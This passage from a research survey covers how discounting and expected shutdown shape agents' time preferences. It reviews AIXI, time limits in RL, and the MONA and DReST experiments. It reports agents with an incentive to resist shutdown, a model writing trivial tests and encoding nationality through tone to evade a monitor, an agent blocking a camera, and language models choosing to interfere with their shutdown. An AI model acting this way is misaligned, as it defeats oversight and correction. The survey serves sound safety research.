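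The chance of being stopped can also change how much an agent explores. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untested option has a 5% chance of giving 1 on every step and otherwise always gives nothing. The agent learns which after one try. That try lowers its immediate reward by 0.45 on average, and brings an average gain of 0.025 on each later step. With a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, the agent expects 9 later steps and a gain of 0.225, so it stays with the safe option. At 0.999, it expects 999 later steps and a gain of about 25, so it tries the untested one. This is a simple case of what Tannira and Bettencourt call exploration as investment.

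An agent that discounts because it expects to be stopped has far more to gain from preventing that than an agent that discounts because it is impatient. Suppose each receives a reward of 1 per step. For the first agent, the future is worth 10 if its chance of surviving each step is 0.9 and 1,000 if the chance is 0.999, so it would give up as much as 990 in reward for that improvement. An impatient agent that also weights each step at 0.9 of the one before would value its future at 5.3 and 9.9 under the same survival chances, a gain of less than 5. An agent that seems short-sighted could therefore have a strong reason to resist shutdown if it is short-sighted because it expects to be shut down.

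Training with a discount factor γ below 1 doesn't by itself make an agent expect to be stopped. Suppose one agent trains with γ = 0.9 on a task that never ends, and another trains without discounting on a task that ends with probability 0.1 after each step. Training could reinforce the same actions in both. Either agent might learn a habit of taking the sooner reward, in which case news about its chance of survival wouldn't change its behavior. Training is more likely to make an agent respond to its survival chance if that chance varies between episodes and the agent can see signs of it.

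An observer who fits a discount rate to an agent's choices can't tell these cases apart. *The anatomy of choice* argues that to understand a person's discounting, a researcher has to compare different accounts of the beliefs behind it. With an artificial agent, the researcher can also change the stated or actual chance of continuing and see whether the choices change, as some experiments with language models do.

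### How a theoretical agent represents its own death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study agents that have no explicit concept of death. Their main example is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

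The probabilities that AIXI gives to its next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, there is a 5% chance that the next observation never comes and the agent can't act again. They prove that the agent behaves as if death were a state it can never leave, where its reward is always 0. The agent can therefore take its own death into account without representing it explicitly.

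For an agent that never stops, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But if an agent can die, shifting its rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because death's value stays fixed at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and an alternative has positive value, and seeks death when rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent terminate itself once it became capable enough to do so, though they acknowledge that such an agent would also be a safety risk.

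They also show that survival can mislead an agent about its risk of dying. AIXI weighs the possibility that its environment is risky against the possibility that it is otherwise identical but safe. Each step it survives makes the safe version seem more likely, and if it died, it would not be there to learn that it was wrong. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that a 10% risk per step and no risk at all are equally likely. After surviving 20 steps, it believes there is only an 11% chance that the risk exists, even if it does. If this agent discounted only because it expected to be stopped, it would become more patient with every step, even though the danger had not changed.

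AIXI can be confident of surviving on its usual path and still expect to die if it left that path. In one example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so its experience gives it no evidence about whether it would survive the jump.

### Real endings and cut-offs

A training episode may end because the task is over or because the designers stopped collecting data. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm should treat these cases differently. Temporal-difference learning normally moves its estimate for a situation towards a target of r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next situation. The target should drop the second term when the task is over, because no reward follows, but keep it when the designers cut the episode off, because more reward would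 have followed.

Pardo and colleagues show the difference in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and episodes last at most 3 steps. They trained three agents with γ = 0.99:

- One treated the time limit as a real ending but couldn't see how much time was left. It always headed for the nearest reward, even when it couldn't get there in time.
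- One also treated the limit as real, but could see the time left. It headed for the nearest reward if it had time and otherwise stayed put.
- One treated the limit as a cut-off. It always headed for the 50, however far away it was.

All three agents had the same rewards, the same γ and the same episode length, yet they learned to treat distant reward differently. The last agent learned to pursue a reward that could take longer to reach than any training episode lasted. It did not need to experience such a long journey, because the value of the reward of 50 could pass back through its estimates from one square to the next.

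The difference also appeared in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When its input included the time left in a 300-step episode, it learned to dive forward at the end to gain a little distance, because falling no longer meant losing later reward. A version that treated the limit as a cut-off trained on episodes of only 200 steps, yet learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two simulated hours.

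If an agent can't see the clock, a time limit looks like a random chance of being stopped at each step, and the apparent chance depends on what the agent does. An agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode sees the episode end on 1/T of the steps it spends there. If it always moves away, it never sees the episode end in that state. Any survival chance it learned from this experience would partly reflect its own behavior.

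An agent that can see the clock may behave differently when the reading changes. In another of the paper's tasks, a car stuck behind a queue can wait its turn or overtake, which is faster but carries a 10% risk of a crash. Agents that could see how much time was left learned to adjust their risk-taking to it. If designers gave such an agent more time, it could drive more cautiously without any change in its rewards. If the clock showed a time far beyond anything in training, the agent's behaviour would depend on how its network generalised.

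### What continues when a language model continues

These accounts assume a single agent that either continues or stops. With a language model, several things could count as the agent, and some can last much longer than others.

| What might continue | What could end it |
|---|---|
| The conversation | The user leaves, or the text grows too long for the model to process |
| The instance, meaning one running copy at work | The task finishes, or an operator halts the program |
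| The weights, meaning the learned numbers that define the model | The developer deletes them |
| The product line, including later models under the same name | The company discontinues it |

A conversation with a 0.8 chance of continuing after each turn lasts 5 turns on average, while the weights behind it may stay in use for months. Promising 20 more turns in a prompt raises the chance that the conversation will continue, but not the chance that the weights or the product line will. A model that responds to the promise may be treating the conversation as the thing that continues, or it may just be planning for the time available.

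Some of these endings are also less final than the death that Martin and colleagues describe. A developer can withdraw a model and later restore it from the same weights. Further training changes the weights, but there is no obvious moment when the old model stops. Whether this counts as an ending depends on what the model values. A change to its goals could matter as much as deletion if it values keeping those goals, but might not matter if it only values having some version of itself keep running.

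A model may also care about results that don't require it to be there. If it wants a program to work and another copy can finish the job, halting the model does little to prevent that result. How much it should discount the finished program then depends on the chance that someone will complete it, which has little to do with the model's own chance of survival.

When a researcher asks a model to choose between 100 dollars today and 120 in a month, the imagined recipient is usually a person, so the relevant risks are that the payer will break the promise or that the recipient will not be around to collect. Neither risk depends on whether the model keeps running. The model may also have learned its answer from people who had good reason to doubt such promises, and may repeat their choices without sharing their doubts. If so, telling the model that it will keep running for years would give it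 no reason to prefer the 120 dollars.

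## Experiments that vary the discount factor in reinforcement learning

The most direct way to study how the discount factor γ affects an agent is to train agents with different values of γ and observe their behavior. Researchers have done this mostly with small agents in games and simulated worlds, usually to find the settings that earn the highest score. Some of their results also show agents behaving as if they had a different horizon from the one set in training.

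### Agents trained with γ = 0 that act for later reward

With γ = 0, an action gets credit only for the reward on the same step, so training should never teach an agent to give up reward now for more later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this holds in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate by predicting users better or by making users easier to predict. Changing users improves accuracy only later, so a recommender trained on immediate results should not learn to do it. Carlsmith's example of an agent that can give points to the next day's agent draws on this work.

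Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward on the current step and 1 less on the next. An agent that looks one step ahead should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5, and an agent with γ = 0 should defect. Krueger and colleagues first trained agents at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. These agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

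They then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, an outer loop ranks the agents, replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned with γ = 0 between rounds of selection. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often ended up cooperating.

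This is surprising because the outer loop ranked agents only by their reward on the last step of each interval, so it did not add up later rewards either. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five cooperating agents, T = 1 and no learning apart from the copying. Under the payoffs above, the example runs as follows:

1. Agent A switches to defecting and earns 0.5, while the others earn 0. The outer loop copies A over another agent, B.
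2. B defects after having cooperated, so it earns 0.5. A has now defected twice in a row and earns −0.5. The loop copies B over A, which changes nothing because both are defectors.
3. A and B both earn −0.5, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The loop copies a cooperator over A.
4. A cooperates but earns −1, because its previous move was to defect. The loop replaces it with another cooperator, which again changes nothing.
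5. A now earns 0 and B earns −0.5, so the loop copies a cooperator over B. All five agents are cooperators again.

An agent that switches to defection benefits once from its earlier cooperation, but its own defection then lowers its reward on every later step. An agent's reward on a single step therefore reflects how it usually behaves, and selection on that reward can favour cooperators. The example is better at explaining how cooperation persists than how it begins. In a population of defectors with T = 1, the first agent to cooperate would earn −1 and the loop would immediately replace it. With a longer interval, it could be earning 0 by the time the loop ranked it.

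An outer loop can also favour cooperation by counting reward over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents cooperated only when T was above 1, because otherwise the total left out the benefit of cooperating. A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best in long trials is also running an outer loop, and its horizon may be much longer than the one γ implies.

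### How Q-learning can cooperate without an outer loop

Some agents learned to cooperate through Q-learning alone, still with γ = 0. They estimated the value of each action as the average reward they had received for taking it. They chose the action with the higher average on 90% of steps and acted at random on the other 10%.

If an agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5, so the agent would defect. But its moves come in runs, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while much of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. The average reward for each action therefore reflects both the action itself and the move that usually comes before it.

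This can keep an agent cooperating most of the time. During a run of cooperation, its occasional random defections earn 0.5 and raise the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. It earns 0.5 on the first step and −0.5 on each step after that, so the average for defecting falls until the agent goes back to cooperating. In these runs both averages stayed near −0.07. An agent that cooperates on a share c of its steps earns an average of (c − 1)/2 per step, so an agent averaging −0.07 cooperates about 86% of the time. Krueger and colleagues report rates of around 80–90%.

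Only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation, and they needed an unusual start. The experimenters gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, and started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. Cooperation persisted when the experimenters ran the agents for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, though they have not proved that it would last indefinitely.

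At γ = 0, these agents' estimates contain no forecast of later reward. They cooperate because of a misleading correlation, not because they learned to value the future, though in this game they look like agents with γ above 0.5. If they instead faced a single choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 on the next step, with no history of runs to mislead them, nothing in their training would lead them to wait. Krueger and colleagues did not test the trained agents in a new task like this.

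To remove the incentive, they moved the agents between copies of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. This made all the Q-learning agents defect and brought cooperation under population-based training down to nearly the original level, though it still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents and T = 1. The method failed in a simulated news site, where recommenders trained with population-based training were more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumes that articles change their readers, so it shows only that population-based training can increase such changes. The increase occurred only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%.

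There seems to be no full published replication of the γ = 0 results. The closest later work studies two Q-learners playing each other. Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that a broad class of such learners always settles into one of two states, and that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether they cooperate. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) uses simulations to predict when pairs of Q-learners that remember one round will cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses a learner that plays against a copy of itself. These papers make it more plausible that details of the algorithm can decide the outcome, but their agents play against an opponent that learns, not against their own previous move.

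*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post by one of the 2020 paper's co-authors, proposes giving the same game to language models. It reports no results and points out two difficulties. The game was meant to compare learning algorithms, so it is unclear how to communicate the goal to a finished model. A language model might also cooperate because it is imitating people who plan ahead, and that would reveal little about what its training rewarded.

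### Acting hyperbolically and learning many horizons

Fedus and colleagues trained agents on many values of γ at once. Their method works because the average of γ^t over all γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1. Weighting the γs differently gives other values of k. A network can therefore use ordinary Q-learning to estimate value separately for each of several γs, and a weighted sum of the estimates approximates hyperbolic discounting.

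Their first test, Pathworld, gives the agent one decision. Path number i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards. During training, the agents faced no risk of being stopped. The experimenters then compared the agents' estimates with undiscounted reward in a world where each episode had a hidden hazard rate, drawn from Sozou's distribution with k = 0.05. In that world, Path 4, which gives a reward of 4 after 16 steps, is worth 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16), or 2.22.

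The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 or more for agents with a single γ. But an agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path, so its less accurate estimates would matter only if it faced other choices, such as a set of paths without that one. The hyperbolic agent also benefited from having the correct k. When its k was twice the true value, its error rose to 0.493. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution instead, its error was 0.235, hardly better than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

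Pathworld tests agents on a hazard that was absent from their training, and the results show that a well-chosen discount function can prepare an agent for such a risk. The agent can't respond to the risk, though, because it has already made its only decision.

Fedus and colleagues then tested the extra horizons and hyperbolic action on Atari video games by adding them to Rainbow, an established Q-learning agent. The new agent beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. To find out which change was responsible, they built another version that learned all the horizons but chose its actions using a single γ. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning to predict reward over several horizons, which may help the network form useful internal features. Hyperbolic action added little, as one might expect in games without the uncertain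 hazard that would make it useful.

The extra horizons improved a simpler agent called C51 in 9 of 10 games, but they worked poorly with Rainbow's method of replaying some past experiences more often than others. That combination lowered performance in 4 of the 10 games.

### What changes when the weights follow the clock

Moghimi and colleagues objected that these agents apply one decision rule throughout an episode, so they built a version that adjusts its weights over time. At step t, the agent multiplies its starting weight on each γ by γ^t, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An agent that starts with equal weights on 0.9 and 0.99 has more than 99% of the weight on 0.99 after 50 steps. These adjustments make the agent's later choices fit the hyperbolic plan it would have made at the start.

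They compared this agent with four others in 50 Atari games, with three runs per game.

| Comparison agent | Games in which the new agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic with fixed weights, no clock | 39 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic with fixed weights, can see the clock | 33 | 8.0% |
| Learns many horizons, acts on the highest γ, no clock | 36 | 17.0% |
| Learns and acts on γ = 0.99 only, no clock | 40 | 51.3% |

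The second row is the fairest test of the new weights because both agents can see the clock. It suggests the new weights help, but by less than the first row implies. The two exponential agents in the last rows had no clock, so their results don't isolate the benefit of hyperbolic discounting. The agent that learned many horizons but acted on the highest γ also beat the single-horizon agent in 30 of the 50 games, by a median of 9.6%. This supports the earlier finding that extra horizons help even when the agent acts on exponentially discounted values.

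All these comparisons use the total undiscounted reward from the game. They show which training methods produce better players, but not whether an agent would take a small reward now over a larger one later.

### An early goal or a late one

An investment task in the same paper comes closer to measuring such a choice. An agent starts with 100 units of wealth and invests it for 10 or 30 periods. Halfway through, it can buy one goal for 100. At the end, it can buy another for 150. Moghimi and colleagues adjusted the investment returns so that both versions covered the same overall span, with the 30-period version dividing it into more steps.

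When the goals were equally valuable, every agent bought the early goal whenever it could afford to. When the late goal was worth twice as much, the agents' choices depended on their discounting. The table shows how often they bought each goal.

| Discounting | Early goal, 10 periods | Late goal, 10 periods | Early goal, 30 periods | Late goal, 30 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 1) | 23.7% | 77.2% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
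| Exponential (γ = 0.99) | 25.7% | 73.5% | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.05 per period) | 28.3% | 73.7% | 43.8% | 58.7% |

A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. If the agent can buy only one goal, it should wait when the discounted value of the late goal, multiplied by the chance of affording it, exceeds the discounted value of the early one. Without discounting, the chance of affording the late goal must be above 50%. For the hyperbolic agent, this threshold is 60% in the 10-period version and 71% in the 30-period version. For γ = 0.99, it is 53% and 58%. Dividing the same span into more steps therefore gives the hyperbolic agent more reason to buy early.

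The experiment doesn't quite show a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture, which is how Moghimi and colleagues interpret the shift. They trained separate agents for the two versions, and no agent abandoned a plan as a date approached. An exponential agent with γ = 0.977 would need chances of about 56% and 71%, so a lower γ might produce much of the same shift. To distinguish the two curves, the experimenters would need more delays, or exponential agents that were equally impatient at one of the delays.

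Risk aversion had a much larger effect. Another agent, also trained without discounting, learned to maximise the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. In the 30-period version with the more valuable late goal, it bought the early goal in 88.9% of episodes, compared with 22.8% for the agent that maximised its average outcome. An observer who saw only the purchases could easily conclude, wrongly, that the risk-averse agent discounted later rewards.

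### The best γ depends on the task

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small grid worlds with ten values of γ. Nine of these values gave horizons from 2 to 512 steps, by the simple measure 1/(1 − γ), and the tenth did not discount. In one task, the agent had to collect 40 rewards scattered in two clusters. The best γ was 0.938 (a horizon of 16 steps) when the clusters were compact and 0.969 (32 steps) when they were more spread out. The best γ was also higher when there were fewer rewards to collect.

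Longer horizons worked better in other tasks. Agents that had to reach a distant goal did well with horizons of 32 to 512 steps. In a third task, where a large reward disappeared after 2,116 steps and smaller ones lay in four rooms, the best horizon was 128 steps. The experimenters scored every task without discounting, yet γ = 1 was not the best choice for collecting scattered rewards. Amit and colleagues found something similar in their robot experiments.

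A higher γ doesn't always make an agent choose the later reward. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where going left gives a reward of 10 immediately, and going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent might therefore go left because its γ is too low to give the 50 much weight, or because its γ is high enough that the −50 cancels most of the 50.

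They also built an agent that learns value estimates for all ten γs and uses a small network to set the weight of each one in each situation. This network learns from undiscounted reward. The agent worked through the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, and its total reward was generally close to that of the best single γ.

The learned weights predicted the agent's behaviour less reliably. In the third task, four runs settled on a γ that worked well for ordinary agents, while five put more weight on values that worked poorly. Every run still learned to collect the large reward in time, including some that favoured a γ with which an ordinary agent failed. Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that results varied between runs and that they need more runs. The agent also kept learning after each switch, with its exploration and learning rates reset, so its success shows that it can adapt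 to a new task, but not which time preference it would have carried over without further training.

### Testing a trained agent with new delays

A direct test of how the discount factor γ affects an agent's patience would stop training, then offer the agent delays it had never encountered. Few experiments do this. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopping robot that kept going far beyond the length of its training episodes, but it never had to choose between a sooner reward and a later one, so the result shows lasting competence and reveals little about time preference. Their grid-world agent did face such a choice, but they fixed γ at 0.99, so the experiment can't show how the agent's patience depends on γ.

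An agent can fail at a longer task without being impatient. Suppose a robot has a 99.9% chance of completing each step without falling, and one fall ends the attempt. It has an 82% chance of completing 200 steps but only a 14% chance of completing 2,000. If it chooses a nearby reward over one 2,000 steps away, it may have learned that it would probably fall on the way.

The four-room task has a similar ambiguity. After collecting the large reward, the agents often missed some of the smaller ones. Samiei and colleagues suggest that too little of the episode remained to collect them all, so the misses may not mean that the agents neglected later rewards.

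Researchers could separate these explanations by first offering the later reward alone. If the agent can't get it, the problem is competence. If the agent reliably gets it but takes a smaller, sooner reward when both are available, impatience becomes a better explanation. Researchers could then find the agent's indifference point at that delay by raising the later reward until the agent switches. They could also have the agent wait in place during the delay, so that a longer delay doesn't require more skill.

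To learn what γ contributes, researchers would have to test agents at new delays after training them to make the same choices in the training tasks, with only the training γ differing between them. If the agents then chose differently, that would be evidence that γ had influenced what they learned beyond the choices it reinforced. None of the experiments by Krueger, Fedus, Moghimi, Samiei and their colleagues includes this comparison.

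## Experiments that train for a chosen time preference

Some researchers try to train a model to have a particular time preference, such as disregarding later rewards or being indifferent to how long it runs. Telling a model to be patient or changing its internal activations can shift its choices temporarily. Training changes the weights, so it could also affect choices in situations the designers never anticipated.

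### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test now to pass it later. An overseer can't penalise such a plan if they don't recognise it, so MONA removes the credit that would reinforce the early steps.

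MONA ignores the later rewards that ordinary training would credit to an action, and adjusts the action at step t according to only two terms:

reward at step t + approval at step t

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. The optimisation itself therefore uses γ = 0.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, and the reward for the second depended on how many of them the code passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the first step with 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, while MONA credits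 it with 0.9 in both cases.

Ordinary training led the model to write overly simple tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests.

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

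### What happened as the horizon grew

Both of these tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world to study longer horizons. The agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 on every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so the agent is meant to get only one reward. But if the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can push both blocks into the hole. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps, for a total of 0.90, and the hack takes 25, for a total of 1.75. The hack then earns more reward if the optimisation horizon is long enough.

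The experimenters varied how many steps of reward the optimisation took into account before it relied on the overseer's approval. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons did well without learning to block the camera.

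Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond this cut-off can still affect the agent indirectly. These rewards influence what the agent will do on its next few steps, which changes how much those steps are worth to it now.

### A short-sighted training signal and a short-sighted model

MONA limits the optimisation horizon, but the resulting model can still choose actions that help later. For example, it might write thorough tests because its overseer approved of them as useful for later steps. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models that learn only to predict the next token but still write coherent paragraphs. How far ahead a MONA agent appears to plan therefore depends partly on how far ahead its overseer looked, as in Carlsmith's example of evaluators who reward expected profit.

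Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's objective gives an agent no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win approval, for instance by making a bad action look useful. The proof concerns the objective, but a trained network can also have habits or goals from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own might carry out a multi-step hack even though MONA gave it no incentive to.

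In one run of the loan experiment, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality only through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, which limited what it tried during training. If a habit can persist despite a direct reward for breaking it, it may also persist after a reward is removed.

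The method also fails if the approval depends on what happens next. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model completed each application, and the result served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, even though the optimisation still covered only one step. Selection between agents might also let later consequences influence what agents learn, as it did for the agents that Krueger and colleagues trained with γ = 0.

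These experiments tested agents on the kinds of tasks they were trained for, so they don't show whether MONA produces a general disregard for the future. An agent trained this way might well wait 5 steps for a reward of 12 instead of taking 10 now, if its overseer had approved of similar waiting. MONA also prevents an agent from learning a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

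### Training agents to be indifferent to how long they run

An agent that expects more reward from a longer run has a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to remove that reason by training agents to have no preference between short and long trajectories. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown. Of two 8-step trajectories, the agent should prefer the one in which it achieves more, but it should have no preference between any 4-step trajectory and any 8-step one.

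Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it over the alternative, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This target does not specify how patient the agent is within a run. The agent can still prefer to collect a reward on step 2 rather than step 7 of an 8-step run, and the researchers encouraged this with an ordinary discount factor (γ) of 0.95.

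Their reward rule, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), has the agent play the same small grid world many times in a series. The agent can't tell which round it is in. On round i, the reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the highest total value the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. The number of possible lengths is k, and N is how many earlier rounds in the series had the chosen length. The experimenters set the constant λ, which is between 0 and 1, to 0.9. It penalises repetition, not delay within a round as γ does.

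Suppose there are two possible lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. On the third round, (i − 1)/k is 1, which gives the following rewards.

| Choice on the third round | N | Multiplier | Reward for all the available value | Reward for half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long again | 2 | 0.9^1 = 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Short | 0 | 0.9^(−1) = 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Dividing by m puts both lengths on the same scale, so the short run can earn more reward even if its coins are worth less. If the agent chose the long run every time, the multiplier would fall to about 0.036 by round 64. The agent can't alternate between lengths, because every round looks the same to it. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

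In their main grid world, pressing a button extended the run from 4 steps to 8. The agent could collect at most a coin worth 2 in the short run or one worth 3 in the long run. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured neutrality in bits of entropy, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it is equally likely to choose either. Usefulness was the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose.

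The ordinary agents averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and nearly always pressed the button. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, and pressed it about half the time.

The usefulness figures leave out what an agent loses by choosing short runs. Ignoring discounting, a perfect ordinary agent would collect 3 per run and a perfect DReST agent would average 2.5, but both would have a usefulness of 1. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also notes that the measure is relative to the length of the run. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because one based on total coins would favour agents that prefer long runs.

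Outside a grid world, designers may not know m, so Thornley and colleagues trained agents without dividing by it. One coin, available at one length, was worth 1, and a second coin, available at the other length, was worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This is a loose standard, since an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length about 89% of the time.

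Thornley and colleagues argue that even a fairly neutral agent would probably not give anything up to influence when it is shut down. They compare it to a person who chooses to settle a question by flipping a coin. It would be foolish for that person to then pay to bias the coin. The argument depends on some further assumptions about how capable agents choose, which they call somewhat speculative.

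### DReST in new grid worlds and language models

The first DReST agents stored a separate rule for each situation, so their results gave no evidence about new grid worlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and tested them in grid worlds they had not seen in training. In a later version of the paper, neutrality in the new worlds was 0.75 for agents trained with PPO and 0.77 for those trained with A2C, another policy-gradient method. Usefulness was 0.74 with both methods, which was higher than that of ordinary agents by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C.

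The ordinary agents were more useful in the worlds they had trained in. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing lengths at random helped the DReST agents avoid overfitting, meaning they learned fewer habits that worked only in the training worlds.

They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% after, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both almost always chose the better option of whichever length they picked.

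A harder test measured whether the models would accept a worse result to influence when they were shut down. For example, leaving the shutdown time alone might give a 50% chance of a short run that scores 4 and a 50% chance of a long run that scores 10, for an average of 7. Interfering might give a 10% chance of a short run that scores 3 and a 90% chance of a long run that scores 9, for an average of 8.4. Interfering lowers the score at each length but raises the average, because the long run becomes more likely. An agent that maximises its expected score would interfere, but a neutral agent would not.

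None of the training prompts involved chance in this way, but the training still had an effect.

| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after | Prompts on which interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0%, 29.7% | 59.4%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8%, 22.7% | 53.0%, 0% |

This is good evidence that the training carried over to a different kind of choice, but the models were not fully neutral. A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to interfere, while Qwen would do so about 30% of the time if it sampled its answers from these probabilities.

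The two models may also have learned different rules. A neutral agent should interfere when doing so raises the score at every length. Qwen favoured interfering in this case, but Llama remained reluctant, as if it had learned to leave the shutdown time alone whatever the benefit. Cullen and colleagues inferred these preferences from the probabilities the models gave to labelled options, so the results concern stated preferences. They plan to test DReST on language-model agents that do tasks on a computer.

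### Discounting between turns

Developers who train language models on tasks with several turns sometimes discount rewards from one turn to the next, which could affect how a model handles delay.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, gets feedback on how well it runs, and revises it over several turns. A working kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version, and a failing one scores 0. Each turn's reward is its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns.

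Suppose the first kernel fails, the second works at half the standard speed, and the third works at 1.5 times the standard speed. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. With γ = 0.4, the first turn's reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4² × 1.8, or about 0.61. With γ = 0.8, it is about 1.79. If each turn's reward were only its own score, the first turn would get nothing, even though it led to the later successes.

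Baronio and colleagues compared γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, and also tried rewarding the model for its highest discounted score instead of the sum of discounted scores. The model trained on the sum with γ = 0.4 did worse on the first turn but improved most over eight turns. The model trained on the highest score with γ = 0.8 did better when it had fewer turns.

They chose the sum with γ = 0.4 for the final model, Kevin, and trained it on four turns per task. They then tested it on new tasks with eight turns, taking the best of 16 attempts at each. Kevin produced a working kernel for 82% of the tasks, the same share as a model trained on single turns. Its kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 times for the single-turn model.

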